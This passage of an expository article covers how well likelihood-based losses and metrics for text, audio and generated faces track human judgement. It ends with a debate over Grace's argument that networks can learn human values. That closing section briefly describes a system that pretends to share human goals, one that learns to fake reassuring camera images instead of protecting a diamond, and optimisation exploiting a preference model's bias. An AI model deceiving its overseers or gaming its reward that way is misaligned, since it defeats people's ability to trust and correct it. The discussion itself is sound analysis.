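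*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why discarding unlikely tokens helps. It proves that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that the model draws only tokens that could really occur in that position. *Mirostat* (Varshney, 2020) controls perplexity directly by adjusting how many tokens top-k sampling keeps as the text grows. With a small fixed number, perplexity tended to drop as the text got longer, which led to repetition, and with a large one it rose until the text became incoherent.

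### Ratings that rise with likelihood and then fall

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured where higher likelihood stops predicting higher human ratings. They asked 146 crowdworkers to use a five-point scale to rate 100 sentences with very different likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell. For a sentence of 30 tokens, the length in the paper's main experiment, this corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

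One prompt was a complaint about a telephone menu. A continuation with a log-likelihood of −229 was a string of invented names, one at −86 was a reasonable sentence, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt.

This relationship is closer than the one Fukiage found for single pictures, where the loss was almost unrelated to how natural a picture looked. But the sentences ranged from gibberish to fluent English, which makes some correlation easy to get. Fewer than 0.5% of the model's ordinary samples were past the turning point, so the fall in ratings mainly affects programs that search for likely text.

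Zhang and colleagues also tried to exploit the rising part of the curve with a sampler that rejected every sentence beyond the turning point and favoured the more likely ones among the rest. In a comparison using about 10,000 samples, it did worse than the usual token-by-token rules at the same level of variety. Nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered most, while all the usual rules did about equally well when variety mattered most.

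### Testing quality and variety together

People who read one sentence at a time can judge its quality, but they can't see what the model never writes. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) introduces HUSE, a score designed to capture both quality and such omissions. HUSE is twice the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell human sentences from generated ones. A score of 1 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 0 means it is always right. For an ideal observer, the score would be 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance.

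An ideal observer needs only two numbers for each sentence: its probability under the model and its probability in human text. The model supplies the first. As a substitute for the second, Hashimoto and colleagues averaged 20 people's ratings of how typical the sentence was. For Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a sentence occurred. The classifier then labels each sentence by a vote among the 16 sentences with the most similar pairs of numbers.

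The evaluation of each system used 100 human and 100 generated sentences. Some tests used a lower temperature t, a setting that raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one token has a probability of 10% and the only other token has 90%, setting t to 0.7 lowers the first to about 4%.

| Task and sampling method | Score from human ratings alone | HUSE |
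|---|---|---|
| Headlines, t = 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Headlines, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.26 |
| Replies in a chat, t = 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Replies in a chat, t = 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Single news sentences, t = 1 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look almost human-written to raters, but a classifier that also used the model's probabilities detected them more easily. Its error rate fell from about 27% to 13%. At the lower temperature, the model was very unlikely to write some good headlines, such as one that used "front office" for a football team's executives.

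Holtzman and colleagues used HUSE to compare sampling methods. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, pure sampling 0.67 and top-k sampling with 40 tokens 0.19. However, the scores are inflated for the methods that discard tokens. These methods scored almost 0 when HUSE was applied directly, because the classifier could recognise human text by the discarded tokens it contained. Readers didn't have this clue and liked the text these methods produced. To correct for the near-zero scores, the researchers mixed 10% of the original distribution back in.

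Unlike HUSE, which needs new human ratings for every system, MAUVE, by Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), is automatic. It uses GPT-2 to turn thousands of human and generated texts into feature lists, sorts the lists into 500 clusters and counts how many texts of each kind fall into each cluster. The counts give two simple distributions, P for the human texts and Q for the generated ones.

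The program then mixes the distribution of human text, P, with that of the model's text, Q, to get R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and calculates KL(P‖R) and KL(Q‖R) for many values of λ. KL(P‖R) is large if the model misses kinds of text that people write, and KL(Q‖R) is large if it produces kinds of text that people don't. Comparing P and Q with the mixture keeps both numbers finite even if the model leaves out some kinds of text. MAUVE combines these pairs into one number that reaches 1 when the two distributions match.

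To test MAUVE, Pillutla and colleagues paired four sizes of GPT-2 with two sampling methods and had 214 crowdworkers compare continuations from these systems and from people. MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with judgments of how human-like the text was, 0.86 with how sensible it was, and 0.81 with how interesting it was. Comparing the perplexity of generated text with that of human text gave a correlation of 0.81 for human-likeness. These correlations are based on only eight combinations of model size and sampling method.

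The perplexity check is also easy to fool. Pillutla and colleagues started texts with random tokens and chose the rest so that the overall perplexity matched that of human text almost perfectly. Their MAUVE score was 0.06, compared with 0.94 for nucleus sampling.

### Whether a lower loss means text that people prefer

The same experiment directly compares loss and preference. The table shows the results for nucleus sampling. Perplexity is smoothed to avoid infinite values when the sampling rule gives a token zero probability. The human score comes from the pairwise choices, and higher is better.

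| GPT-2 version | Parameters | Smoothed perplexity on human text | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 25.9 | −15.9 |
| Medium | 355 million | 18.8 | −3.4 |
| Large | 774 million | 14.9 | 12.6 |
| XL | 1.56 billion | 13.7 | 15.7 |

Here the loss ranks the models in the same order as people do, except that with pure sampling people preferred the small model's text to the medium model's. The models are also old, and they come from a single family and differ mainly in size, which is the case where the loss is most likely to agree with people.

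The relationship between loss and human judgment can reverse when developers turn a language model into a chat assistant. Training on ordinary text teaches a model to predict whatever might follow a question on the internet, including jokes, insults and more questions, but an assistant should answer the question. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of good answers, and often with a reward model fitted to people's choices.

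Suppose 20% of replies on a forum are careful answers, and a model has learned this exactly. Tuning raises the share of careful answers to 98% and changes nothing else. A reader who always prefers a careful answer, and otherwise has no preference, would choose the tuned model's reply 89% of the time. But tuning also makes the other 80% of real replies 40 times less probable, which raises the average loss on real replies by 2.6 nats per reply. For replies of 50 tokens, this would raise a perplexity of 12 to about 12.6.

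The same conflict appears without any tuning when the sampling rule changes. For GPT-2 XL, switching from pure to nucleus sampling raised the smoothed perplexity on human text from 11.4 to 13.7, while the human score rose from 9.0 to 15.7. Without smoothing, the loss would be infinite on any passage that contains a discarded token. If a rule discards 3% of the probability at each step and the model's probabilities are accurate, only about one in 440 human passages of 200 tokens would contain no discarded tokens.

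A chat assistant's perplexity on web pages is therefore a poor measure of the quality of its answers. The loss before tuning can still be informative, because it measures how much the model has learned about language, including the wording of good answers.

### When better prediction stops resembling human prediction

People also predict the next word as they read, and they read expected words faster. After "I purchased a", most people would read "banana" faster than "cassowary". A word's surprisal is the negative log of the probability a model assigns to it, which is also that word's contribution to the loss. Psychologists can therefore test whether people read more slowly at the words that add most to the loss. They first predict reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves.

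Until about 2020, models with lower perplexity generally predicted reading times better. In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) found the opposite with 17 newer models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and eye movements from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the fit to both datasets got worse with each increase in model size.

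Reading times predicted from the larger models were too short for names, nouns and adjectives. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (2024) found that model size had the strongest effect on the rarest words, which large models predict too well to match human reading times. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fitted those times best after about two billion tokens of training, and that the fit then worsened.

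Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the drift to memory. A child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", such a model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't. Models also retain the current text almost perfectly. When a passage appears twice, they predict the second copy with near certainty, but people speed up much less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

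Michaelov and Levy (2026) offer another explanation in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*. They propose that reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how often one word follows another. People spend less than 250 milliseconds on a typical word, which leaves little time to work out the meaning of everything before it.

To test this, the researchers took language models from three families at many stages of training. For each model, they calculated how closely its surprisal followed the statistics of word pairs and people's reading times. Within each family, these two measures had correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 when reading time meant the time people spent on a word before first leaving it. But the best language models fitted reading times slightly better than the word-pair statistics did, so something else must also contribute.

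Newer results limit how widely either explanation applies. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on the same Chinese text and tested them against three collections of eye-movement data. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time. Only numbers in the same row are comparable, because the collections differ in size.

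| What people read | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Bigger models did better on the novel and worse on the news and encyclopedia-style texts. This may be because a novel contains fewer facts that a model knows and a reader does not, but the three collections also had different readers. Models that more closely resembled simple word statistics tended to fit the news and encyclopedia-style texts better, but this pattern was less clear for the novel.

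The result also depends on what researchers measure. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) examined the N400, a brain response related to a word's meaning that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after the word appears. Beyond two billion training tokens, larger models and longer training gave a worse fit to reading times but a better one to the N400. Timkey (2026) found that word probabilities explain the early stages of reading but not why people go back and reread.

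A large model's intermediate layers may contain more human-like predictions than its output. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers extracted predictions from every layer of 30 models. Predictions from intermediate layers fitted reading times better than those from the final layer, and the fastest reading measures matched earlier layers. However, the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results, which makes a good fit easier to find.

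None of these studies measured whether people liked a model's writing, so they do not show that larger models write worse. They do weaken Huszár's argument about likelihood, which assumes that viewers have learned the true probabilities and find a sample bad when it surprises them. As a language model gets closer to the true probabilities, the probabilities it assigns to words can become worse predictors of how much those words surprise readers.

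### What waveform and spectrogram errors miss

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure values, or samples, often 16,000 or more per second. Squared error compares two recordings sample by sample, and it can be large even when they sound the same. At 16,000 samples per second, a pure tone of 1,000 hertz repeats every 16 samples, so a delay of eight samples, or half a millisecond, changes the sign of every value. The delayed tone sounds the same as the original, but its squared error against the original is four times that of silence.

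The delay has changed the tone's phase, its position within the cycle. Flipping the sign of a whole recording has the same effect on the error and is also nearly inaudible. Squared error has a similar problem with random sounds. Two recordings of steady rain can sound alike although none of their samples match, and the squared error between them is then about twice the error between one of them and silence. A model that minimises squared error and can't predict the individual drops should therefore output something close to silence, the audio counterpart of a blurred lawn.

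Many audio losses use spectrograms instead. A program cuts the recording into short overlapping pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece and discards the phase. The delayed tone now has almost no error. But a spectrogram loss still compares values at the same time and frequency. Suppose a singer's note rises from 200 to 206 hertz, half a semitone. Its overtone at 4,000 hertz moves to 4,120 hertz, into a former gap between overtones. Many listeners would notice only a slightly higher note, but the error would be large across much of the upper spectrum.

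Uncertainty about pitch also leads to averaging. If an overtone could be at several frequencies, the spectrogram with the lowest squared error has a weak smear across all of them, which makes a voice sound muffled or buzzy.

Discarding phase can also hide differences that people hear. A click and a short burst of hiss can contain the same frequencies at the same strengths and differ only in phase. If each sound fits inside one piece, their spectrograms without phase are identical, even though a listener can hear the difference. Losses that use pieces of several lengths reduce this problem, because shorter pieces show more precisely when the sound occurred.

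### Fréchet Audio Distance and its replacements

Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) applies the formula behind FID to the features of a network trained on sound, originally VGGish. When its inventors tested it on music with artificial distortions, FAD had a correlation of 0.52 with listeners' judgements, while the squared difference between spectrograms had almost no correlation with them (−0.01).

That result did not hold for every kind of sound. *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared FAD with people's ratings of generated environmental sounds. With VGGish features, the rank correlation was below 0.1. With the same formula but features from another network, PANNs-WGM-LogMel, it was above 0.5, both for sound quality and for how well the sound fitted its description.

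*KAD* (2025) proposes replacing FAD's formula with the Kernel Audio Distance, which, like CMMD for images, does not assume that features follow a bell curve. The paper reports that this distance needs fewer samples than FAD and matches listeners' judgments more closely.

*Towards Evaluating Generative Audio* (2025) found instead that FAD agreed with listeners' ratings better than the kernel distance did. The ratings came from tests in which people rate several versions of a recording against the original. Features from a higher-fidelity audio compressor also worked better than those from an older one. The two papers used different sounds and features, so neither result shows which formula is better in general.

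*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025) separates three choices behind any such metric: the real music used for comparison, the features and the distance. It proposes MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD), which combines the MAUVE calculation with features from MERT, a network trained on unlabeled music. According to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), FAD correlates only weakly with human preference for music. The tutorial notes that researchers have validated MAD on only one collection of preferences, so its advantage may not extend to newer generators.

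A distance between collections of songs cannot identify a single bad song, so *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* calculates FAD for each song separately. It reports that these scores can help find unusual samples and predict how good they sound.

### Asking listeners

*Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (Grötschla, Solak and colleagues, 2025) tested such metrics against a much larger set of human judgements. The researchers generated 6,000 songs with 12 models and had about 2,500 people make 15,000 comparisons between pairs of recordings. They used the answers to rank both the models and the metrics, and released the songs and answers.

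Twelve models form 66 pairs, so an even division would give each pair about 227 comparisons, with a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Direct votes between two models could then reliably detect a 60% preference for one of them, but not a 53% preference. Combining results across all pairs makes the ranking more precise, but small differences between good models remain hard to measure even in a study of this size.

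Automatic metrics do not yet reliably measure what listeners hear in generated audio. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compared generated music with music by human composers and found that metrics including MAD and KAD were often inconsistent with one another. In *A Curious Case of the Missing Measure*, Turian and Shier (2025) argue that the problem grows as generators improve, because automatic measures miss subtle differences that listeners hear easily.

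Some synthetic speech is now also close to real recordings. Minixhofer (2025) released more than 11,000 listener ratings of such speech in *TTSDS2*, along with a benchmark covering 14 languages. The benchmark's test recordings can be replaced with new ones, so a system cannot score well just because it trained on the old ones.

### Where text and sound differ from images

A loss that rewards a compromise between several plausible details produces blurred hair in pictures and muffled voices in sound. Text models avoid this fault because they must choose one token and cannot output the average of "door" and "window". The comparable fault in text is safe, repetitive sentences, which come from searching for the most likely text rather than from training on likelihood.

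Readers can see every token, so text also has no equivalent of the faint grain that accounted for more than half of the loss in Ho and colleagues' diffusion model. This may be one reason perplexity has been a fairly good guide to the quality of text from models of the same kind. But much of the loss on text comes from choices that hardly matter to readers, such as whether a tennis player "withdraws from" a tournament or "bows out of" it.

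The largest inaudible errors in sound come from timing and phase. Converting audio to spectrograms removes many of them before training. No comparably simple step removes the invisible detail from a photograph or the differences between interchangeable wordings of a sentence.

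## What realistic generated faces show about what a model has learned

Some writers on AI risk have treated realistic generated faces as evidence that a network can learn a complicated human concept from examples. The argument depends on how real such faces look, which psychologists have measured in many experiments. People's accuracy at telling generated faces from real ones ranges from worse than guessing to 85%, depending on the generator, the pictures and the viewers.

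### Faces that people took for photographs

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 315 people to tell photographs from faces made by StyleGAN2, a GAN. The participants saw 128 faces and were right 48.2% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Another 223 people rated the generated faces 7.7% more trustworthy than the real ones. *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026) summarises these results.

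In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reported that people judged generated White faces to be human more often than real human faces. The participants who made the most mistakes were the most confident. The effect may be specific to White faces, which are heavily over-represented in the training data.

One explanation for why generated faces look real uses a theory in which every face is a point in a space, with the average face at the centre and unusual faces towards the edges. Real faces already cluster near the centre, and GAN training seems to strengthen this tendency. Viewers may then mistake a generated face for a real one because it looks average and familiar.

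In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) showed participants a photograph and a face generated by StyleGAN3 side by side and asked them to pick the generated one. Two groups of ordinary participants each scored 42%. Super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, scored 54%, which was not reliably better than chance (50%).

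Other participants first had about five minutes of training. They saw six generated faces with visible faults, such as three incisors instead of four, and did ten practice trials with feedback. Ordinary participants then scored 48% and super-recognisers 64%.

The score was 42%, so someone who reversed every answer would have been right 58% of the time. The generated faces and the photographs must therefore differ in a way that people see but misinterpret. Some of the difference could come from how the researchers chose the faces, since they left out any with hats, glasses or hands over the face.

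A computer can also find differences that people misread. According to Popular Science's *Some people think white AI-generated faces look more real than photographs*, a program that Miller and colleagues built told real faces from generated ones 94% of the time. If half the faces were real, the total variation distance between the two sets was at least 0.88.

### Results with newer generators

Diffusion models have not always fooled people as well as GANs did. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people aged 18 to 30 photographs of real people and faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, for 2.75 seconds each. Participants were right 65.5% of the time, calling about 74% of the photographs real but 43% of the generated faces. They also found the generated faces slightly more distinctive than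 the photographs, the opposite of what the averageness explanation predicts for GAN faces.

Sulimani and colleagues also found an accuracy of about 65%, although they had converted the pictures to greyscale and cropped out the hair. They had matched each generated face to a real one on age range, eye and hair colour, and facial structure. Even so, the 54 participants rated the generated faces as more attractive, at an average of 4.58 out of 7, compared with 3.55 for the photographs.

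In Kim and Kim's study, each generator wrote a description of a real portrait and then made a new portrait from that description. Overall accuracy was 85%. Participants on phones recognised 88.3% of the portraits from Google's Imagen 3 as generated, and 79.9% of those from ChatGPT-4o.

*AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (2025) also used faces made with ChatGPT, but its participants recognised only 20% of them as generated. They correctly identified 62% of the real photographs, so their overall accuracy was 41%. The studies used different pictures and viewers, and their results show that we can predict little about how often a generator's faces will fool people from its name alone.

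### Grace's argument

Katja Grace (2022), of the research group AI Impacts, discussed generated faces in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay on whether advanced AI would threaten human survival. She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. In his example, an AI that valued everything people value except avoiding boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated endlessly.

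Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Someone listing human values from memory may forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Networks trained on photographs rarely make that kind of mistake. Grace had seen almost no obviously malformed faces on a website of generated portraits, although one looked like "neon green goo".

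Her argument has five steps:

1. The concept of a human face is too complicated for anyone to write down in full.
2. Networks can still learn it from examples without leaving out anything important.
3. Human values are also too complicated to write down, but a network could learn them from examples too.
4. The learned values would be close to human ones, and more data would bring them closer.
5. A small difference may be acceptable, because people's values also differ from one another.

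Grace offers this as a possibility, except if training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share our goals. Such a system's values could be very far from human ones.

### From a low loss to a convincing face

The face experiments provide little evidence on whether a low training loss leads to convincing faces, because they did not compare models with different losses. In the closest evidence, Nierula and colleagues found that people were fooled more often by versions of a GAN with a lower FID, but FID was not the training loss.

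The experiments support Grace's second step even when people detect most of the fakes. Her argument only requires the pictures to have the essential features of a face, which is a lower standard than passing for a photograph. In Kim and Kim's study, the phone users who did best tended to look for unusual textures and a painting-like appearance. A portrait can have both of these faults and still have the facial features in the right places.

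Fukiage's experiment with upside-down eyes and mouths also suggests that models learn how the parts of a face fit together, not only which parts to include.

However, viewers can overlook missing details. Few people would notice a missing incisor unless told to count teeth. Rare faults are also hard to find in small samples. Grace shows eight faces that she did not select for quality, and all of them look normal. If 30% of the generator's faces were malformed, all eight would still look normal about 6% of the time. A fault that affects one face in a thousand would be absent from a random sample of 80 faces 92% of the time.

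Viewers who judge one face at a time also cannot tell which kinds of face the model never produces. Similarly, a system could learn the most common human values but miss those of a minority, and each of its answers might still seem reasonable.

### From looking right to being right

Some critics of the argument point out that people are much better at recognising faces than at recognising good outcomes. A picture that looks like a face to everyone is, for most purposes, a picture of a face, but a plan can look good to everyone and still turn out badly. In one example from the discussion, a system guards a diamond that the owner watches through a camera. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner might think it was safe. A system that learned from the owner's approval could learn to produce reassuring camera images instead of protecting the diamond.

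People's judgements can be misleading even for faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 participants ranked sets of four faces. The researchers told them that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Among the photographs alone, participants tended to give higher ranks to the faces they considered more attractive. They did so even when the researchers asked about image quality, although the effect was stronger when the question was about aesthetic preference.

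The researchers then used these choices to simulate a public leaderboard. More attractive generated faces scored about 124 points higher than less attractive photographs, enough to win about two in three comparisons. A network trained on such rankings would learn to score attractive faces higher, even if its developers only wanted it to recognise good images.

Other critics object that a system could predict people's values accurately and still pursue something else. A face generator is trained to make faces, so learning the concept and acting on it go together. Defenders of Grace's argument reply that developers could use a learned model of human values as the system's goal, provided that networks learn those values before becoming too powerful to correct. Experiments on faces cannot settle this disagreement, because a face generator has no separate goal to compare with what it has learned.

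### From sampling to optimising

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, responded to the face argument, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He meant an image made by taking a network that scores how face-like an image is and adjusting the pixels until the score is as high as possible, rather than a typical face produced by a generator. The result would probably exploit the network's errors and look nothing like a face, much as Chen's noise images exploited the gaps in FID.

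Defenders of Grace's claim answer that nobody generates faces by maximisation. Generators draw samples, and the claim was about what they learn, not whether a classifier can withstand an attack. One defender tried a form of maximisation on a GAN by setting all its random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got an ordinary face.

The most probable input to a generator does not necessarily produce the most probable image, because an image's probability also depends on how many inputs lead to something like it. A generator can turn one group of similar inputs into nearly identical images and another group into very different ones. Karczewski and colleagues used diffusion models to search for the most probable images and found cartoons and blurred pictures. A model that produces convincing faces when sampled can therefore produce unconvincing ones when a program searches for its most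 probable images.

How much this weakens Grace's argument depends on how an AI would use the values it learned. An AI that only proposed the kinds of plans people already make and approve of would resemble a face generator. Critics reply that such a system could not do much better than the people it learned from, and that developers who want better results will have it search for the highest-scoring plans.

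Searching for the highest-scoring plan makes rare errors much more important. Suppose one plan in a million is disastrous but scores higher than any good plan. A system that picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a disastrous one, while a system that picks the highest-scoring of ten million random plans is almost certain to choose one. The consequences of an error also differ, since a user can delete a malformed face but may not be able to undo a disastrous plan.

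*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* includes a test of optimisation on faces. The researchers gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted its starting noise in 20 steps to raise the score from HPSv2.1, a model of human preferences that is also supposed to reward images for matching the prompt. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. But the faces' average attractiveness, which another network estimated on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87, even though the prompt was for an unattractive face.

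The optimised pictures still showed recognisable faces, probably because the program could change only the starting noise, which the generator then turned into an image. What the generator had learned about faces limited how strange the results could become, but it did not stop the search from exploiting the preference model's bias. A program that could change every pixel directly would not have had this limit.
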